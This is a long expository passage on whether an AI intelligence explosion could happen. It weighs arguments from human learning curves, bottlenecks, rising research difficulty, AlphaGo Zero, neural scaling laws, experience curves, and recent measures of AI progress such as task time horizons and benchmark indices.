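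The passage dates from 1998, when Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the novelist Vernor Vinge's prediction of runaway machine intelligence, and thirteen did. Hanson's own comment criticised a scenario in which an artificial engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes slightly less time than the one before. If the first round took one month, infinitely many rounds would fit into 101 months. Hanson objected that the engineer would make the easiest improvements first, so the task would get harder.

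How much harder it gets determines p. Suppose the engineer works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, I, and the work needed for the next 1 per cent grows as I^h. Each round then takes a time proportional to I^h/I. The percentage growth rate is proportional to I^(1−h), which gives

dI/dt ∝ I^(2−h).

If the work never gets harder, h is 0 and p is 2, so the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity. If the work grows in proportion to intelligence, h is 1, so every round takes a month and growth is exponential. If the work grows as the square of intelligence, p is 0, so growth is linear. Hanson's students, like the pianist who learns twice as fast but faces twice as much work at each level, are evidence that h is well above 0.

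But they are poor evidence about p, because I in this equation is the ability that produces the improvement, which for a student is the ability to learn. To estimate p from people, we would need to see their ability to learn rise substantially and then measure how much faster it rose afterwards. If that ability hardly changes in fifteen years of school, the student's grades can't show how a large increase in it would affect further improvement.

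We could therefore learn about p from human learning curves only if people could rework the system they learn with. They can change a small part of it, for example by learning to read, but nobody can add neurons or give their existing ones a better learning rule.

Yudkowsky (1998) made a similar objection that December, after Hanson had repeated the points about IQ and engineers on an email list. He replied that Hanson's examples involved "a total lack of positive feedback". Rising IQ scores meant that brains had improved, but evolution, the process that designed them, had not. Similarly, Moore's law improved chips but not the brains of the people who designed them. When a fixed ability keeps working on the same problem, its gains naturally dwindle.

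Hanson (1998) replied that this was a theory of a "magic something else". He argued that people's knowledge, communications and design tools had all improved. If these improvements didn't count as feedback, Yudkowsky had to believe that some other ingredient of intelligence had not changed for ages and would have enormous effects once somebody improved it.

Hanson was right that "a total lack" goes too far. Engineers did use faster computers to design faster computers, and Moore's law didn't speed up. But only the computers improved, and the engineers thought no faster than before. The kind of self-improvement that sounded like magic in 1998 is also fairly concrete now. An AI system can help to design chips, make the training of its successor more efficient, adjust its own internal weights or rewrite the software around it. Nobody has been able to do the equivalent to a brain. We don't yet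 know how large the returns are, and we can't find out from human learning.

### One brain design

In 2017 Yudkowsky added an argument from biology. Suppose a complex mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex machinery in the brain must therefore be nearly universal, and even geniuses have the same basic design as everyone else. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain, for example, wasn't a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast.

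The range of human ability may be a tiny part of what is possible. Yudkowsky argues that the failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build a rocket would have been a poor reason to conclude that people would never walk on the Moon. The program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself.

This is a strong reply to Caplan, and to Chollet's claim that people with extremely high IQs would already dominate the world if brainpower mattered so much. It also weakens Hanson's comparison between intelligence and betterness. People outperform chimpanzees at almost every intellectual task, so many abilities can improve together. But evolution took millions of years to produce that advantage, and many separate changes may have contributed.

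The reply also makes it harder to use human differences as evidence for an explosion. If the range of ability among people is too narrow to show a limit on what machines can do, it is also too narrow to show that their returns will stay high. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

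### What experts learn from

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) starts from research on human expertise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hanson's. In Sotala's account, experts are people who have built good mental representations, patterns they use to recognise what to notice, what to expect and what to do. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows how to respond, while a novice has to reason through the options and often chooses wrongly.

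People build these patterns through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters become experts because they face similar problems every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer, so long experience doesn't reliably make them better. On this view, expertise takes years mostly because people need that long to get enough useful feedback, and a machine that could get the same feedback faster could learn in less time.

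Sotala also looks at how far human experts fall short of what is possible. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, predicted political and economic events more accurately than professional analysts with access to secret information. Although the superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Yet people can typically track only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. Sotala thinks a machine with more working memory could use far larger models, and that even a few extra factors might bring large gains.

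Sotala concludes that we know of no meaningful minimum for how long a machine would need to reach superhuman ability, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant force within days or weeks. This is a modest claim, since the lack of a known minimum doesn't make a short time likely.

The same research suggests that learning takes a minimum amount of time in some fields, because thinking faster doesn't make some kinds of feedback arrive sooner. A forecaster who predicts events 300 days ahead has to wait 300 days to find out whether they were right. In mathematics and programming, a machine can check many answers almost immediately, and Sotala suggests that AI might improve itself through those fields first. Improving AI falls somewhere in between, because a system can check a piece of code in seconds but may need a long training run to test whether an idea works.

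### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's main arguments against an intelligence explosion don't depend on machines being like people. One is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. AI development also requires energy, raw materials and factories, and Thorstad considers it implausible that all of these could speed up a thousandfold.

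Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist. In his reply to Chollet, he imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, but who have only computers to work with and can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that their progress might speed up only 50 times. By Thorstad's reasoning, about 2 per cent of the original work then can't be accelerated, compared with 10 per cent in Thorstad's example. The two therefore disagree mainly about the size of the bottleneck, and even 10 per cent would permit a tenfold speed-up.

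Bottlenecks can also move. Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around them, which is why the economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. Tomasik is less optimistic and compares AI with a plant whose growth depends on its scarcest nutrient. One sector of an economy can grow very fast for a while, but slower sectors hold back the economy as a whole.

### Harder problems

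Thorstad's other main argument is that good ideas become harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more and hired far more researchers.

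Thorstad makes a better version of Hanson's point about students. He argues that ideas run out for any researcher, so replacing people with machines wouldn't solve the problem, although machines may master existing knowledge more easily.

Still, the semiconductor figures don't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings, at the usual rate of one every two years. An eighteenfold fall in productivity over that period means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Human researchers could keep up only by growing in number. If machines had been doing the research, and each doubling had raised their output by 20 per cent, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

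To rule this out, Thorstad also needs to claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The evidence is that progress in chess, Go and other tasks was linear while computing power grew exponentially. For chess and Go, at least, progress looks linear only if it is measured in Elo ratings instead of odds. Thorstad invites opponents to suggest another plausible measure that shows steady exponential growth. METR's measure of the length of the tasks AI can complete has since shown such growth, although *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cautions that this length could go to infinity without the system being as intelligent as a person.

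Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the version published in 2024. The later wording fits the evidence better. Harder problems make an explosion less likely than Good supposed, but whether they prevent one depends on how quickly the researchers improve.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists have a model that weighs these two forces against each other. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, technology A improves according to

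dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Research labour is then C·A, where C is the available computing power, because twice as efficient software can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If C stays fixed, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so the returns to capability, p, are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

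Small differences between λ and β matter a great deal. In this invented example, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in both cases.

| λ | β | p | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback from automating this research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible ways around two bottlenecks: the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the cost of computing power for experiments.

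A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guesses that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. So even researchers who take the idea seriously think there is about a 40 per cent chance that the explosion wouldn't speed up progress that much.

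The follow-up says that both papers rely heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so they aren't independent evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and that the models have the wrong form. It finds some evidence that returns are increasing, but considers this highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. One response to it proposes studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for a lot of data or its limited ability to keep learning on the job.

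The models also leave out much of what Good had in mind. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, when A stands for efficiency, the result is an explosion in the number of artificial researchers, not in how intelligent each one is. Making them more intelligent as well could only speed up the explosion. However, p may change along the way, and estimates from a few years of data can't show whether returns will stay above or below 1 over a thousandfold improvement.

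### Which versions survive?

People can barely change how they learn, so their learning curves don't show what happens to a learner that can change how it learns. The simplest version of the argument, that machines will improve slowly because people learn slowly, therefore fails.

Hanson's argument about separate skills is still a reason to expect uneven progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers can't be scored cleanly. But an AI system doesn't need every skill to improve AI. For example, it can write better training software without getting better at humor. Uneven progress would prevent an explosion only if a lagging skill was essential to AI research. Judging which experiments are worth running may be such a skill, because the results are slow to arrive and hard to score.

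The argument from harder problems holds up best, but the figures for drugs and semiconductors are better evidence for it than learning curves are, because they measure the difficulty of discovery more directly. A student learns things that other people have already discovered, in an order that a teacher has chosen, and can look up the answer when stuck. Researchers have none of these advantages, so their progress could slow down much more or much less than a student's.

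Caplan is right that growth eventually levels off, and Yudkowsky agrees that physical laws set a limit. But a limit rules out an explosion only if it is close. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course in which progress first speeds up as machines shorten each round of research, then continues exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally slows as it nears a limit. Taken as a whole, this course is an S-curve, like the ratings of the young German chess players.

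Progress could be fast even if p were low, because p determines the shape of the curve and k determines its speed. If AI systems made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, the curve would keep its present shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

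## What changes when the learner is a machine?

A machine's learning curve can have the same shape as a person's but take far less time. The rating of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, rose steeply and then flattened, as chess players' ratings do, but the steep part lasted a day or two instead of a decade.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, knew only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and suggests moves, with a search that uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' winners more accurately, which makes the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that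 each round improves the program slightly and gives it better games to learn from.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe two separate training runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games played | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Layers in the network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Test opponent | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
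| Result over 100 games | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee trained for several months before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. The longer run produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

In DeepMind's internal tournament, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and about 1,900 for the older program Crazy Stone. The first training run got from Crazy Stone's level to AlphaGo Lee's in less than 36 hours, gaining more than 1,200 points a day. In a separate 40-day run, the last 1,446 points took most of the time, at about 40 points a day. The comparison between runs is rough, but the slowdown is very large. As in chess, the slowdown is in rating points. Those last 1,446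 points still raised the program's odds against AlphaGo Lee from even to about 4,000 to 1.

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly per hour but very slowly per game. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the program's 4.9 million training games. The program averaged about 19 games a second, with about 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. At that pace a 200-move game would take 80 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games must have been in progress at once.

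The program had a tighter feedback loop than any pianist, because its opponent and teacher improved exactly as fast as it did. Its learning curve still flattened, which is some evidence for Hanson's view that self-reinforcing processes slow down. But training changed only the numbers inside the network, not the network's design or the training method, so the program never became a better learner in the way Good had in mind.

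### Scaling laws

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If a model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how the average loss falls as the model, its training data or the computing power grows.

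*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss followed a power law in each of these three inputs, with some trends holding over a more than ten-million-fold range. The exponents were 0.076 for model size (the number of adjustable parameters), 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing power. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 per cent. Halving the loss through computing power alone would take about a million times as much computing power, compared with ten times the practice for a factory worker whose exponent is 0.3. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends ending but noted that they must eventually flatten, since the loss can't reach zero.

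Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that limit into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a text will say next. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve. This has the same form as the power law of practice, with E in place of the best time a person could ever reach.

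Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the earlier advice on how to spend a computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a tenfold increase go mostly into a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, so a fitted exponent can partly reflect how well researchers trained the models. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same computing budget, it clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

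Developers no longer strictly follow the 2022 advice either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers train small models on many more tokens because they are cheaper to run.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the part of the loss above E falls roughly as the one-third power of both data and model size, and as the one-sixth power of computing power. Halving that part takes eight times the data and a model eight times as large, and so 64 times the computing power. The exponent for computing power is larger than 0.05 partly because it excludes E, the loss that no training can remove.

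Liu and Gore attribute these exponents to the way current models compute their predictions. They think better data or a better design changes only the coefficients in front of the powers, which lowers the curve without making it steeper. They acknowledge that this hypothesis needs more testing and that most researchers instead trace the exponents to patterns in the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) supports the majority view by predicting the exponent for data from two statistics of a text: how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next token. The predictions closely matched measurements on models trained from scratch on two collections of text.

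### Why the curves look alike

In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) proposes a single theory of why people, factories and neural networks have similar learning curves. A learner meets one situation after another and, in the simplest version, masters each the first time it occurs. The learner's level is the chance that the next situation is one it has already mastered.

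If there are K situations and all are equally common, the share still unmastered after t encounters is (1 − 1/K)^t. This is an exponential approach to a limit. But in most complex activities a few situations are common and a great many are rare. Suppose the k-th most common one turns up with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), where a smaller β means more rare situations. The unmastered share then falls as a power law,

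t^(−β/(1+β)).

If β is 1, the exponent is 0.5, so the learner needs four times the experience to halve the errors. If β is 0.43, the exponent is 0.3, and halving them takes ten times the experience. The learner is equally capable in both cases, and only the mix of situations differs.

Novikov reports that the same formula came separately from research on assembly and repair work and from the theory of neural networks. Murre and Chessa also got a power law by averaging fast and slow students, and a neural network can produce one by itself because different components of its error shrink at different speeds. Novikov concludes that a learning curve mostly reflects the learner's surroundings and can't show how the learner works inside.

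Players whose ratings look alike on a graph can learn in different ways. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. But it didn't learn ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn in their first lessons, until much later in training.

The similarity between scaling laws and the power law of practice is therefore weak evidence that machines learn as people do. Novikov's model also gives some support to those who doubt an intelligence explosion. If rare situations cause the slowdown, a machine in the same surroundings will meet them too, and each further gain will require a multiple of its earlier experience. But the model assumes that the situations a learner already knows don't help it with new ones, so a system that generalised well could do better than the formula predicts.

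### Constant and growing inputs

A machine's improvement may slow with experience exactly as a person's does, yet the machine can still improve steadily over the years if its experience grows fast enough. Suppose that for both, error is proportional to total experience raised to the power −0.3, and that both have an error of 100 after their first 1,000 hours. The person then adds 1,000 hours a year, while the machine's total quadruples each year.

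| Year | Person's total hours | Person's error | Fall during the year | Machine's total hours | Machine's error | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | – | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 81.2 | 18.8% | 4,000 | 66.0 | 34.0% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 71.9 | 11.5% | 16,000 | 43.5 | 34.0% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 61.7 | 6.5% | 256,000 | 18.9 | 34.0% |
| 11 | 11,000 | 48.7 | 2.8% | 1.05 billion | 1.6 | 34.0% |

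The person's progress has almost stopped by year eleven, while the machine's error is still falling by a third a year. Yet both lie on the same curve when plotted against hours of experience. The person couldn't keep to the machine's schedule in the third year, because going from 4,000 hours to 16,000 would take 12,000 hours of practice and a year has only 8,760.

The machine's error rate falls exponentially towards a limit, which is what psychologists mean by "exponential", while the number of tasks it completes per mistake grows by 52 per cent a year, which is what forecasters mean.

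Engineers have known for decades about the relationship behind the table. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Wright's law generalises this to

c = a·x^(−w),

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the number made so far, a is the cost of the first and w sets how fast costs fall. If production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), then

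c = a·e^(−wgt),

and the cost falls by a constant percentage each year, like the price of computer chips under Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit this derivation to Sahal, who published it in 1979.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They repeatedly fitted each law to the early years of a record and used it to forecast the later ones. Wright's law did best, closely followed by the law that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Sahal's derivation also predicted exponents that closely matched the measured ones.

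This supports the arithmetic of the example better than it supports the claim that experience is the cause. Lafond and colleagues warn that cause and effect may run the other way, because lower prices raise demand and therefore production. They also cite work on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) studies American arms production in the Second World War, when demand depended largely on the war rather than on prices. Growing experience and technical progress from elsewhere lowered costs by roughly similar amounts. If AI is similar, its progress would slow but not stop when its inputs stopped growing.

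Some arguments against an intelligence explosion assume that resources stay fixed. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, argued that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence, so each generation of machines would improve less than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a capable machine could get more computing power.

In a simple model, whether machine intelligence levels off can depend on whether computing power grows. Suppose a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2, and the work required grows as the square of the intelligence aimed for. If a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence, successive machines reach 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 and never pass 4. If each generation also has twice the computing power of the one before, and its output doubles accordingly, they reach 2, 4, 8 and 16. Naam acknowledged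 that the original calculations left out the benefit of new hardware over time.

### Copies and parallel learning

A pianist can't hand fifteen years of practice to a pupil, who has to start from the beginning, and the pianist's skill disappears when the pianist dies. AlphaGo Zero's skill is stored as a list of numbers that anyone who has it can load into another computer. Copying a skill this way takes far less work than learning it, and developers can continue training a system from where it stopped. But a thousand identical copies of a Go program play no better than one. Copying speeds up learning only if the copies do different things, such as gathering separate experience or working on different parts of a problem.

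Ten people who each practise the piano for a year can't pool their practice to produce one pianist with ten years of it. Neural networks can partly pool theirs, because many processors can each process different examples and then combine the results into a single adjustment. Kaplan and colleagues found that the benefit fades above a "critical batch size", the number of tokens worth processing before each adjustment. This was one to two million tokens for their largest models, and it rises as models improve, by about 65 per cent for every 10 per cent fall in loss according to their formula. They calculated that making the best use of a billion times more computing power would require less than twice as many successive adjustments.

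That calculation used their advice to increase data slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned. Liu and Gore's theory is also less favourable to parallel learning. They argue that training depends mostly on how far the adjustments have moved the model, and that the size of a safe adjustment grows only as the square root of the batch size. Processing four times as many examples at once would then allow adjustments only twice as large. Parallel learning is still a strong reason to expect faster progress, but a thousand processors won't train a model a thousand times as fast as one.

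### Changing the method

Engineers can redesign a machine's network, which nobody can do to a brain. Silver and colleagues measured how much this helps in Go by training four networks with different designs on the same fixed set of games. Switching to a newer type of layer added more than 600 rating points, and combining two separate networks into one added around 600 more. With both changes, the network would be favored to beat the original by odds of about 1,000 to 1.

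They also trained a network with the same design on games between people. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

In a scaling law, a better method usually appears as a lower coefficient. Under Liu and Gore's formula, reducing the coefficient for computing power by 10 per cent lets a model reach the same loss with 47 per cent less computing power. Ten such improvements would reduce the requirement more than 500-fold, although the tenth may well be much harder to find than the first. A method that raised the exponent would do even more. If the exponent in the worked example rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the machine's error would fall by 43 per cent a year instead of 34. Liu and Gore hope that researchers will find designs with better exponents, but they know of no sure way to find them.

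AI systems, rather than people, could find the same improvements. In the feedback equation, p would then depend on how much a more capable system speeds up the search.

### Examples and experiments

Machines usually need far more examples than people do, which tends to slow their progress where examples are scarce. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. The keenest pupils in Stanovich's account read ten million words a year, so they would need about 100,000 years to read as much. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is imperfect because people also learn from speech, sight and touch.

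Making models larger reduces the problem somewhat. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reached the same loss with fewer examples than small ones. The problem also doesn't arise in games, because a computer programmed with the rules can generate as many examples as it needs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which used AlphaGo Zero's approach to reach superhuman strength within 24 hours in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It started from random play each time, so it reused the learning method from Go but none of the skill.

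The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out that the program's mastery depended on accurate simulation of millions of games, while most real-world problems are messier. No simulation can yet replace a trial of a new drug, for instance. A thousand copies of an AI system could supervise a thousand year-long trials at once and have all the results after a year. But ten such trials would take ten years if each had to build on the previous result, however many copies there were. Waiting for experiments therefore slows machines more when the experiments must be done in sequence than when they can all be done at once.

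### What could stop inputs from growing

Fourfold growth is hard to sustain because the amounts of experience soon become enormous. If the machine's first 1,000 hours cost $100 million and the price of an hour halves every two years, year eleven alone would cost about $2.5 trillion. The factories and energy supplies that Thorstad counts as bottlenecks also take years to build.

Data may run short sooner, since people have written only so much text. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if the model or its data grows while the other stays fixed. Liu and Gore are less worried because they think a model can keep improving by training on the same text again, once that text is large and varied enough. Systems can also generate new data in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the answers.

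Space launches have followed Wright's law closely, and the central forecast in *From Sputnik to Starship* is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. That forecast assumes that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year. If the payload grew more slowly, costs would also fall more slowly, even if Wright's law held perfectly.

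The machine in the worked example would slow down in the same way if its yearly hours stopped growing after year eleven. Its error would fall by 15 per cent in the first year after that and by under 3 per cent in the tenth. By then it would still be gaining hundreds of millions of hours of experience a year, but it would improve only as fast as the person who practises for a thousand hours a year.

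## Is AI's own improvement speeding up?

AI systems have improved quickly since 2022 on every common measure, but whether the pace has risen depends on the measure. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores has risen in almost a straight line. The error of OpenAI's base models barely changed for three years and then began to fall steeply. These trends differ partly because of the units, as with chess ratings, and partly because the measures cover different parts of a model's ability.

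Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI was improving itself, since more computing power or better ideas from people could also speed up progress. Most of the evidence on causes comes from inside the AI companies, which decide how much of it to publish.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Each model then tries every task six times. Its chance of success, p, falls as the tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve that can take the form

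p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls. When t equals h, the odds are even. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, which is a success rate of 80 per cent.

The unit measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model works. The people in METR's tests start without any background, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours and perhaps take someone who knows the project much less. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

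*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

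The doublings seem to be getting faster, which would mean growth is steeper than exponential. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 could be between 5 and 66 hours. The last doubling time would be eight months at 5 hours, the slowest in the table, and about six weeks at 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

Technical choices affect the estimates more as a test runs out of hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated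 growth for those models from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

On both sets of tasks, growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole record, so it has probably sped up at least once. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It saw no point in fitting an S-curve, because growth had not yet slowed and the data contained almost no information about a ceiling.

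By May 2026 the best public model, an early version of Claude Mythos, had reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection affects the level of the curve more than its shape. In the formula above, the 80 per cent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon as long as b doesn't change, so both double at the same pace. METR finds that their trends are very similar. The second objection is harder to answer, because METR itself expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work and has found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

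In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded to both problems with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time in the earlier chart as four months. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

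### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which models a system's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. This is close to the Elo formula, with benchmarks as the opponents. Models that never took the same test can share a scale because other models link the tests together. As with rating points, a fixed gain in C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount.

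Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, a gap equal to about four months of progress at that pace. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November noted that this beat the earlier trend. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Two high scores in one month could mean that progress is speeding up, or that both models came a little earlier than the old trend predicted.

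The same progress can appear as a straight line on the Epoch index and as exponential growth in time horizons. If the index rises 14 points a year while time horizons double every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to about five points. Results from a single benchmark, WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, show both patterns. In an April 2026 analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that an index built from WeirdML results had risen in a straight line, with no sign of acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into hours of human work and finds exponential growth, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling about every five months.

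The other three measures in Epoch AI's analysis did accelerate, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so its scores may leave out much of the benefit of these changes. The acceleration looks like what happens when a player of a brain-training game finds a better method. The player improves faster, but may not find the next method any sooner.

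### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and reason. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that they had not seen in training. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token that scaling laws describe. The table converts it into a probability, assuming natural logarithms.

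| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
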